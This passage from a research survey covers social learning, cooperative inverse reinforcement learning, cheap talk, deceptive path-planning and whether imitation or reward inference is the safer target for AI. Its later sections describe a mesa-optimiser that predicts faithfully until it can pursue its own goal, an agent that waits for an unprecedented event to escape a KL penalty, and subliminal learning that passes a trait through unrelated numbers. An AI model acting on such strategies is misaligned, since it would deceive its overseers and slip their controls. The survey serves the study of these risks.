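People watched more than the model predicted in all four experiments, even though its formula seems to favour watching. They also occasionally watched the agent that the model predicted they would ignore. Ying and colleagues suggest curiosity or caution as explanations. The penalty for watching was also low, at a third of the penalty for taking a step, and the experiments never varied it.

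### Inferring goals or learning when to copy

People might manage all this with less reasoning. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that they learn from reward when copying pays, just as they learn which foods taste good. In this model, an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as its colour and the share of other people who chose it. After each outcome, every feature's weight changes by

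learning rate × (reward − predicted value) × feature

Suppose the weight on other people's choices is 0.5, the colour's weight is 0, and the observer picks an option that 80 per cent of others chose. The predicted value is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the weight on others' choices to 0.548, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.468. If following the crowd keeps bringing smaller rewards than predicted, the weight can become negative, and the observer will then favour options the crowd avoids.

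Schultner and colleagues tested the idea in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, one of two colours gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Participants saw what 100 earlier players had supposedly chosen, though a program had generated the choices. For some participants the crowd mostly chose the better colour, and for others the worse one. After 50 choices, everyone faced two new colours. On their first choice between these, 92 per cent of the people whose crowd had been helpful followed the majority, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

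The same pattern appeared when participants saw other players' earnings instead of their choices, and when there were four options. When participants saw both choices and earnings, they followed whichever had predicted their own reward. Participants whose crowd had been helpful also moved further towards a stranger's estimate in a different task, judging the number of items on a screen. In the sixth experiment, participants learned less about a colour when the crowd's choices also predicted the reward, as expected if one learning process handles both. The model fitted the data better than fixed copying rules or value shaping in every experiment.

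A crowd that usually picks what is worse for the observer might have different goals or might be wrong. A reward learner doesn't have to distinguish between the two. Borsa and Heess's artificial learner didn't have to either, and it came to take the fruit its teacher avoided.

The accounts make different predictions when the observer's own reward changes. Suppose a participant has learned to follow a yellow-loving mentor because yellow gems were worth more, and the experimenter announces that purple gems are now worth more. A participant who has inferred the mentors' preferences should switch to the purple-loving mentor immediately. One who has only learned that following the first mentor leads to high rewards should keep doing so until the rewards are lower than expected. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' third experiment comes close to this test, because the relevant feature changed from choice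 to choice and participants switched mentors accordingly. However, they made several choices of each kind, so they could have learned some of this from their results.

The accounts also differ on how a learner judges a new mentor. An observer that infers preferences can tell from a few visible choices whether a stranger is worth copying, while a reward learner has to rely on features it has encountered before, such as belonging to a majority. Participants in Taylor-Davies and colleagues' study usually followed the right agent after only watching it, which reward learning alone doesn't easily explain.

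The models also differ in how they treat a mentor whose goals oppose the learner's. Witt and colleagues' model can give a companion's good result almost no weight, but it can't count that result as a bad sign. Schultner and colleagues' model can, because its weights can become negative. Most people did follow the minority when their crowd had been unhelpful. We can't tell from Taylor-Davies and colleagues' results whether people use opposed mentors in this way, because their two agents took different paths, so following one looked the same as avoiding the other.

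No experiment has compared the two kinds of account directly. Ying and colleagues tested their model only against reduced versions of itself. Schultner and colleagues did not include a model that infers goals, and their participants saw only totals for a crowd, which gave them little to infer goals from. Schultner and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover such inference and suggest adding inverse reinforcement learning to it. People may well do both, inferring preferences when they can watch someone closely and relying on past results when they see only a star rating.

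### Observers with tastes of their own

In most of these experiments, the researchers used points to give participants preferences they didn't already have, such as for yellow gems. This made it easy for participants to keep their own goals apart from other people's. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) used real tastes in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*. Hungry participants first bid for snacks, then tried to learn which snack another person had chosen from each of 20 pairs. They saw each pair 30 times, and after each answer they received feedback that was right 80 per cent of the time.

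The 31 participants made more errors when the other person's taste differed from their own. This would be reasonable at the start, since people often like the same things. Suppose a participant begins 70 per cent sure that the other person shares her preference, and each correct piece of feedback multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by four. After one correct piece, her confidence in the right answer rises from 70 to 90 per cent if they share the preference, but only from 30 to 63 per cent if they don't. Once she has received five more correct pieces than incorrect ones, it exceeds 99 per cent in both cases, so her starting belief should hardly matter by the end.

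Yet people still made more errors on the differing pairs in the last ten rounds, when their performance had stopped improving. The best-fitting model therefore included a second bias, a lasting pull towards the participant's own favourite when choosing. Another 30 people showed both biases when they had to learn a set of "correct" snacks and didn't know that these were anyone's preferences, so the pull seems to be a general feature of learning about things one likes or dislikes. People who knew they were learning about a person made better first guesses, apparently because they considered which snacks were popular.

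In simulations using participants' real preferences, these biases raised accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on average, and by more when feedback was less reliable. When the researchers randomized the preferences, so that one person's tastes no longer predicted another's, the biases lowered accuracy. Relying on one's own tastes helps when the mentor is typical but hurts when the mentor is unusual, which is when the observer most needs to get the mentor's preferences right.

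Tarantola and colleagues only asked participants to predict another person's choices, so their experiment doesn't show how much reward an observer loses by misjudging a mentor in this way. The experiments with points don't show it either, because their participants knew exactly what they wanted or could find out by collecting a few items. Someone choosing a career has to discover what they want while watching what others do, and may come to want what the others want.

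## Mentors that teach, compete or hide their goals

The mentors in the earlier sections behaved as they would have with nobody watching. A mentor that knows an observer will act on what it sees has to consider how each move changes the observer's beliefs as well as the state of the world. It may take a slower route that is easier to understand if it wants the observer to succeed, or a misleading route if the observer's success would hurt it.

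### A reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the case of complete agreement. In their game, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot act in the same environment. At every step, both observe the state, choose actions, see each other's choices and receive the human's reward. The reward function has a parameter θ that only the human sees, though both know how likely each value is. The rules don't require teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them.

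In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who acts as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot concludes that the human likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Their combined total rises from 46.92 to 51.

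Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, the human should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). A human acting alone would make one of each only when θ is 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total by only 0.4 per cent, from 69 to 69.27, because the human usually has a clear favourite. But the example proves that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even one that assumes it is watching an expert.

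Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simulated grid. In the first half of each run, the human steers the robot while it observes. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward at each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the robot infers the weights by a maximum entropy method. An expert human goes straight to the best square and stays there, which teaches the robot where the peak is and little else. A teaching human chooses the path τ that maximises

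φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much teaching matters. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot. In one map with two areas of high reward, the teaching path visited both.

The researchers tested both kinds of human on 500 random sets of weights. They measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights, and measured in two other ways how far its inference was from the truth. Teaching did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962. An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the leftover variation, so values this high mean the advantage was very consistent, but they don't measure its size. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be slightly imperfect,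 because many reward functions share the same perfect path.

Computing the best pair of policies is hard. A single planner can solve the game for both agents because the robot only has to track its current belief about θ, not the whole history. But the planner must choose what the human would do under every possible θ, and the number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human taught, and the robot earned more by interpreting the human's actions as teaching. These solutions assume that the two agents can agree on their policies in advance, which a person and a newly bought robot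 can't do.

### Showing and doing

The teaching human in the grid was a program that knew how the robot learned. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, work that dates from 2016, tested whether real people teach in a similar way. Their model of a teacher has three layers. Someone simply doing a task takes a noisily efficient path. An observer uses that assumption to infer the reward function R from a path j. A teacher then chooses among paths according to what this observer would infer:

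P(teacher takes j, given R) ∝ P(observer infers R from j)^α

The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher prefers the clearest path.

Suppose goals X and Y are in the top corners of a small grid and the agent starts in the middle of the bottom row. It can reach X by going left and then up, or up and then left. Someone heading for X without trying to teach takes each route 47 per cent of the time. Someone heading for Y ends up at X by mistake 1 per cent of the time by going left first and 5 per cent by going up first, since up is also on the way to Y. If the goals are equally likely beforehand, an observer is 98 per cent sure of X after seeing the first route and 90 per cent sure after the second. A teacher with α = 1 takes the two routes almost equally often, but one with α = 20 takes the clearer route on 83 per cent of its trips to X.

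In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner would do after watching them. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing a partner the goal took the clearer path on an average of 1.82 trips out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. The people showing the goal did this even though reaching it would have revealed it anyway.

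The second experiment, with 58 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe or lost the person 2 points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while people demonstrating it walked over several kinds of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. Demonstrators revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task. The two groups earned about the same because there was no penalty for extra steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward people would give up in order to teach.

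A standard inverse reinforcement learning program recovered the true rewards better from the showing paths, even though it treated them as ordinary attempts at the task. But a clone would reproduce the back-and-forth walking, which was useful only while somebody was watching. A teaching mentor's demonstration can therefore be a better guide to its reward function but a worse policy to copy.

### Teaching a learner with its own preferences

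Even a teacher's clearest demonstration can fail if the learner is unwilling to follow it. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that shows a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. The paper's learner tries to match the teacher's feature totals as closely as its own preferences allow.

In the corridor, let the features again be presence at A and presence at B, and suppose the learner refuses to enter A. The teacher demonstrates its best policy, which has feature totals of 10 and 0. The learner can achieve totals of 0 and b, where b is anything from 0 to 10. The distance between its totals and the teacher's is √(100 + b²), which grows with b, so the learner stays in the corridor, which has no value for either of them. If the teacher demonstrates going to B instead, the learner can match it exactly, for a value of 9 under the teacher's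 reward function.

A learner-aware teacher demonstrates the best policy that the learner is willing to follow. Tschiatschek and colleagues compared this teacher with one that ignores the learner's preferences, in grids where stars were worth 1, plus signs 0.9 and dots 0.2. Green markers were near the stars and yellow markers near the plus signs, and each learner preferred to avoid some of the markers.

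| What the learner avoids | Reward after a teacher that ignores this | Reward after a learner-aware teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green within 1 cell | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Green within 2 cells, and cells with yellow | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Green within 2 cells, yellow within 1 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Green within 2 cells, yellow within 2 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The 7.20 in the second row is what a learner would earn by collecting plus signs instead of stars, nine tenths of 8.00. The scores use the teacher's reward function, and the learner's preferences only limit what it will do. A learner-aware teacher therefore maximizes its own reward function within those limits, which may be different from helping the learner satisfy its own preferences.

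A teacher that doesn't know the learner's preferences can infer them from how the learner responds. When the corridor's teacher demonstrates A and the learner stays put, the teacher can rule out every policy that spends time at A, because the learner would otherwise have moved closer to the demonstration. The best remaining policy is to go to B, so the teacher demonstrates that next and the lesson succeeds. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that this kind of search achieves a reward close to that of a fully informed teacher, though the number of lessons it needs can grow exponentially with the number of reward features. In simulations, two adaptive teachers came close to the informed one within a few rounds. These methods rely on the learner responding sincerely, and a learner that understood the procedure could feign reluctance in order to get lessons it liked better.

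### Learning a partner's reward during the interaction

A self-driving car approaching a crossing has to infer what a pedestrian wants without a series of lessons, while its own movements affect what the pedestrian does. Implicit imitation assumes that the learner has no such effect on the mentor. If the car never slows down, pedestrians will wait at the kerb, and if it ignores its own influence, it may wrongly infer that they prefer to wait.

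A car and a pedestrian both try to avoid a collision, but each also tries to get across first. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this situation to motivate a method for agents whose rewards may be related in any way. Earlier interactive methods assumed that the two reward functions were identical or exactly opposed.

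The method has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the learner interacts with its partner and finds the reward function that makes the partner's moves most probable, given the learner's own behaviour. In the outer loop, the learner changes its behaviour to earn more of its own reward, taking into account how the change will affect the partner and therefore what the learner infers next. Mao and colleagues prove that the process converges to a point where small adjustments no longer help, though a larger change still might.

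They tested the method in a simulation of a robot finding its way around a person. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the robot assumes or knows | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both reward functions | −20.22 | −12.98 |
| Learns the person's reward by interacting | −21.09 | −13.16 |
| Assumes that the person shares its reward | −54.20 | −38.09 |
| Uses conventional inverse reinforcement learning | −101.45 | −41.40 |

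Treating a partly aligned partner as fully aligned hurt both of them. In a more competitive game, two agents knew which of two landmarks was the target and tried to keep an adversary away from it. Conventional inverse reinforcement learning gave the agents 13.09, far more than the 5.03 they earned when both reward functions were known. This is probably not a real advantage, because the adversary in the evaluation followed the reward function that the program had inferred for it, so any error in that inference was also built into the opponent the agents were tested against.

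### Messages that cost nothing

A mentor whose goals conflict with the observer's may want to reveal only part of what it knows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analysed this for messages that are free to send and impossible to check, which economists call cheap talk.

Suppose a newcomer asks a shopkeeper how far along a one-kilometre street the station is. Only the shopkeeper knows the distance t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 kilometres. The newcomer walks a distance a and loses (a − t)², so they want to walk exactly as far as the station. The shopkeeper wants the newcomer to walk 50 metres too far, past the shop, and loses (a − t − b)², where b = 1/20.

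The shopkeeper can't convey the exact distance. If the newcomer believed whatever number the shopkeeper gave, the shopkeeper would add 50 metres. If the newcomer subtracted 50 metres, the shopkeeper would add 100, and so on. But the shopkeeper can credibly say which of a few wide stretches the station is in, because a false answer would send the newcomer much too far.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives the boundaries of these stretches. A newcomer who knows only the stretch walks to its middle. At a boundary tᵢ, the shopkeeper must be indifferent between the two neighbouring answers, so the shopkeeper's ideal distance, tᵢ + b, must lie halfway between the two middles:

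tᵢ + b = (tᵢ₋₁ + 2tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/4

Rearranging gives tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b, so each stretch is 4b longer than the one before. When b = 1/20, the difference is 200 metres. Three stretches of 133, 333 and 533 metres fill the street, with boundaries at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four stretches would not fit, because even if the first had zero length, the other three would need 200 + 400 + 600 = 1,200 metres.

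The newcomer therefore walks about 67, 300 or 733 metres. A shopkeeper who knows that the station is at 133 metres wants the newcomer to walk 183 metres, which is equally far from 67 and 300. If the station is any closer, the shopkeeper prefers to give the first answer, which is true.

| Difference in goals | Most stretches possible | Newcomer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 7 | 57 metres |
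| 50 metres | 3 | 126 metres |
| 100 metres | 2 | 176 metres |
| 200 metres | 2 | 247 metres |
| 250 metres or more | 1 | 289 metres |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. As the goals move apart, the shopkeeper's answers become less precise, and once the goals differ by 250 metres or more, the newcomer learns nothing from them. The table gives the most informative outcome for each difference. There is always another outcome in which the shopkeeper's answers mean nothing and the newcomer ignores them, and neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

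The shopkeeper also suffers from being hard to believe. With a difference of 50 metres, the shopkeeper's average loss is 0.0184, but it would be 0.0025 if the shopkeeper could credibly promise to tell the exact truth.

### Actions that cost something

A mentor's movements, unlike a shopkeeper's answer, use up time and reward, so a mentor gives up some reward when it misleads an observer. Suppose the mentor in the corridor dislikes company at A and can lose an observer by walking two steps towards B and then turning back. The four extra steps lower the value of A from 10 to 6.56. If company lowers the mentor's reward by 0.2 per step, being followed leaves it with 8, so it goes straight to A. If company lowers its reward by 0.5 per step, being followed leaves it with 5, so it takes the detour. An observer can therefore assume that the mentor is walking towards its goal if it knows that company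 lowers the mentor's reward by less than about 0.34 per step.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to the cheap-talk model a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. Almost every sender still exaggerates. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so they would take a truthful report to mean a lower number than the real one. Senders therefore incur the penalty for lies that don't mislead anyone on average. In the street example, shopkeepers would reveal the shorter distances, because each distance would get a different exaggerated answer. They couldn't fully reveal the longest distances, because the street ends at one kilometre and the answers would bunch together there. A larger penalty reduces both the exaggeration and the bunching.

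Kartik's examples include stock analysts, who tend to give inflated recommendations when their firm has an underwriting relationship with the company they are rating. He also notes that senders in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the cheap-talk model predicts, and that people seem to dislike lying even when it carries no penalty. A human mentor with somewhat different goals may therefore be more informative than the table of distances suggests.

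### Hiding a destination

A mentor can also hide its goal through the path it chooses. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) imagine a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy wants a path that keeps the observer from identifying the real goal, which is the opposite of what Ho and colleagues' teachers want.

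Their observer considers a goal more likely the more progress the traveller has made towards it. For each goal, it takes the cheapest cost from the traveller's present position and subtracts the cheapest cost from the start, and the goal with the lowest result is the most likely. A step is deceptive if the real goal isn't the single most likely one. Near its destination, the traveller can no longer hide. If a is the cost from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to a decoy and c the cost between the two goals, every step is revealing once the traveller is closer to the real goal than

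β = (c + a − b)/2

With a = 10, b = 8 and c = 6, β is 4. At a point between the goals, 4 from the real one and 2 from the decoy, the observer's figures are 4 − 10 and 2 − 8. Both equal −6, so the goals look equally likely. With several decoys, the traveller can hide its goal until its distance from the real goal falls to the smallest β.

Masters and Sardina compared ways of reaching this last deceptive point, beyond which hiding is impossible, on 50 problems from video game maps. They checked each path at several stages on the way there.

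| Path | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% of the way | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route to the goal | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| To a decoy first, then the goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the last deceptive point, then the goal | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, avoiding every revealing step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the destination completely made the route only 15 per cent longer than the shortest one, while the obvious trick of visiting a decoy made it 74 per cent longer. Early in a trip, the destination was usually hard to guess even when the traveller wasn't trying to hide it.

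These results depend on a naive observer that assumes the traveller is trying to be efficient. The observer also looks only at the traveller's present position, so it can still favour the decoy after the traveller has passed through it without stopping, though a person would probably notice. An observer that expected deception would discount what it saw, as Kartik's receiver does, and Masters and Sardina suggest that one who met the same traveller repeatedly would adapt. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, point out that existing methods don't apply when the observer can block the traveller, and they design policies for that case based on the value of information.

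A disguised path still reveals facts about the environment. The mentor that walks two steps towards B can mislead an observer about its goal, but it still shows the observer that the right-hand passage is open. An observer using implicit imitation would add those two steps to its model as its first evidence about the way to B, the site the observer prefers.

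## Copying behaviour or inferring the reward: which is the safer target for an AI system

Most of the observers discussed so far had their own reward function for judging a mentor. An AI system has only the objectives its training gives it, so its designers have to decide what it should learn from people. They can train it to act as people act, or to infer what people want and pursue that. Either approach will lead to some mistakes, and the safer approach is the one whose mistakes do less damage.

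### The case for copying

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue for copying by considering the worst outcome, human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, so it probably won't do this.

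The argument requires only that the mentors wouldn't end humanity, not that they are good people. It doesn't protect against ordinary wrongdoing, because an AI that faithfully copies a fraudster will commit fraud.

A system that maximises an inferred reward function is not limited to what people do. Suppose a building has 100 rooms that people avoid because they are dangerous. A system that copies people avoids them too. But suppose an inferred reward function has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly rating each room above every place people go. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and a system that searches for the highest reward will find it. With 1,000 rooms, the chance is over 99.9 per cent.

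This advantage depends on the copy remaining faithful. The online post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* points out that this is hard, because the model must keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long periods. Suppose a copier makes a mistake on a fraction ε of its actions in the states its mentor visits. Over T steps it makes about Tε initial mistakes, but each can lead to errors on all the steps that follow, so the total can grow as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the total could be about 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

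### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator designed for environments that never restart, where it can't practise and then start again after a disaster. The imitator keeps many models of the mentor, each weighted by how likely it is to be correct, and updates the weights whenever it sees the mentor act.

At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability any kept model gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the mentor to choose.

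| Model of the mentor at the junction | Weight | Chance of turning left | Chance of turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers left | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prefers left | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Prefers right | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. With α = 0.15, it drops the model that prefers right, so it turns left with probability 0.8, turns right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.1. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three models, so it turns left with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.6.

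As long as the true model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator's own probability of taking an action can't exceed the mentor's. When the imitator asks the mentor for help, the mentor chooses the action. So if the imitator asks with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the mentor acted alone, and an action the mentor would never take has zero probability.

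Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most α/w, where w is its initial weight. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If there are |A| possible actions, then

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where the sum runs over all future steps. Because the total is finite, θ must shrink towards zero. The imitator's behaviour also converges to the mentor's, provided that it never drops the true model. Under the same condition, and if the environment treats an action the same way whoever chose it, events that are very unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the imitator.

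They illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow that client's preferred pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. Most steps required no recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on about 4 per cent of those that did.

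At one point, the most likely model gave one recommendation a probability of 0.22, while other models in the set gave it probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The imitator therefore made that recommendation on its own with a probability of only 0.11.

The guarantees are far weaker than this performance suggests. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on Σ θ³ in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed the number of steps. Over 32,768 steps, the limit on bad events is below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), so it gives no protection against a one-in-a-billion disaster. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds depend badly on w, and that the method needs a well-chosen α and an exact model of the mentor in its list.

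*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post introducing the work, describes another use for asking the mentor for help. Training might produce a model containing a mesa-optimiser, a learned process with its own goal. Such a model could predict the mentor correctly until it had a chance to advance that goal. If the imitator had also kept an accurate model, the two models' predictions would then differ, and the imitator would probably ask for help.

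### Could a predictor develop a goal of its own?

Cohen and Hutter discuss a related objection that they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky. To predict people very well, a system may have to decide what to think about, and the part that decides would have accurate prediction as its goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so that part might try to take control.

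Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would need a model of what its decisions affect. The simplest model that fits its experience is one in which its decisions affect only the computation that produces the next prediction. A model in which they also affect the outside world would have to include how they change a physical computer and, through it, everything else. Nothing in the part's experience would support this extra complexity, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects before it produces an output. The part's goal also ends once the prediction is made.

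This is a good reply for a system that only predicts. It is less reassuring if developers later reward the system for the results of long tasks, because its experience then includes the effects of its actions on the world.

### The case for inferring the reward

Ng and Russell motivated inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 with the idea that a reward function describes a task more compactly than a policy and transfers better to new situations. People's wants usually change less than their circumstances, so a system that knows what they want can work out what to do when, for example, a shelf blocks the usual passage. It may also find better methods than any person has used.

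The main objection to inferring the reward is that behaviour doesn't determine it, and a powerful system may push any error in the inferred reward to an extreme. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that when resources are limited, maximising only some of the features people care about can be arbitrarily bad for them, because the system may sacrifice all the others.

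In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what they are. The cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a formal version of this idea. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, while asking first is worth 6 if the person knows the answer and can stop a bad plan. The machine therefore has a reason to ask even though its only aim is to help.

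The machine's reason to ask disappears as it becomes confident. If it puts the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent, asking is worth only 0.01 more than going ahead, so even a small drawback to asking would outweigh that benefit. This is appropriate if the machine is right, but if every reward function it considers leaves out something important, further evidence may make it confident in a wrong one.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator also relies on having the mentor's true policy among its hypotheses. If that policy is missing, the imitator still takes an action on its own only if every model it has kept gives the mentor a nonzero probability of taking it. A reward maximiser, by contrast, picks the action with the highest estimated reward, and that estimate may be high only because it is wrong.

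### Keeping a reward maximiser close to a copy

Developers of language models have combined the two approaches. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. The penalty is usually a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. If the predictor gives an answer 1 time in 1,000 and the new model always gives it, the penalty is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

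Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this restraint can fail because the predictor only approximates the people it learned from. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the predictor gives pressing it a 1 per cent chance because its training data don't rule this out. A new model that presses the button 1 per cent of the time incurs no penalty, though its divergence from the people is infinite.

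The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that treats every computer program as a possible model of the human and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. For any model of the human, there is a second model that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and maximises reward from then on. If the second model takes 20 more bits to write, it starts with about a millionth of the first model's weight. Human behaviour before the event can't reduce this relative weight, because both models predict it equally well.

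An agent could therefore wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to maximising reward, with a total penalty of at most about 20 bits over the rest of its lifetime. More training data would help only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. In an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, they found that the predictor did not readily rule out simple behaviours and that an agent trained for reward exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

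One proposal is to replace the ordinary predictor with the imitator that asks for help. This imitator is designed to underestimate the probability of each human action. If the true model is in its set of models, it gives zero probability to any action the human would never take, which makes the penalty for that action infinite. The proposal couldn't be tested because the ideal imitator requires too much computation and nobody yet has a good enough approximation.

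### Does a copier acquire its mentor's goal?

A copy can behave safely in familiar situations and still pursue a different goal elsewhere. Suppose A, on the left, is the only lit site in the corridor, and three learners always turn left in training. One has learned to turn left, another to seek A and the third to seek light. If someone moves the lamp to B, on the right, only the third turns right.

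*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. In one game, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often missed it. They distinguish this from a loss of ability, because the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

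These agents learned from rewards, not demonstrations, but Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes two conditions for it. Either the training situations aren't varied enough, or something else correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. A copier faces both conditions when its mentors' behaviour fits several goals.

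A model that learns from many people has a further reason not to adopt any one person's goal. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) considers language models trained to predict internet text. Someone can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by multiplying two primes, but a model that has seen only 8,633 has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, people make errors without trying, but the model has to predict which errors each person will make. A model that predicts a person's errors correctly isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person.

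The same distinction applies to goals. Suppose half of all authors write "left" 90 per cent of the time and the other half write it 10 per cent of the time. A good predictor gives "left" a 50 per cent chance at first, 82 per cent after seeing an author write it once and 89 per cent after seeing it twice. It has learned both preferences and uses the text to infer which one applies, without having to prefer either word. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being human, so it would be surprising if a model that learned to do it thought the way humans do.

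Critics reply that the task doesn't determine what kind of system learns to perform it. One commenter on the essay objects that its argument supports a claim about the training task, but its conclusion is about the models. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects similarly that people are also predictors at one level of description, since their brains predict what they will sense next. A model with limited computing power may predict a person's reasoning most efficiently by carrying out the same steps. It might then also reproduce some of that person's motives, at least while writing in that person's voice.

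Yudkowsky's argument is therefore good evidence that a predictor doesn't have to share its authors' goals, but it doesn't show that the predictor has no goals or that its goals are non-human. It also applies most directly to models that have had only this first stage of training. Developers usually then train a language model to act as one consistent assistant, which gives it a narrower set of behaviours from which to acquire a goal.

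### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also pick up a preference from demonstrations that seem to have nothing to do with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers, trained a copy of the original model on the rest, and asked the copy for its favourite animal. When the teacher had been told it loved owls, the share of students' answers naming owls rose from 12 per cent to over 60 per cent.

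Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. They give a mathematical reason why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights are the shared starting weights plus a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output on the training examples. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The product of this movement with Δ is

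Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

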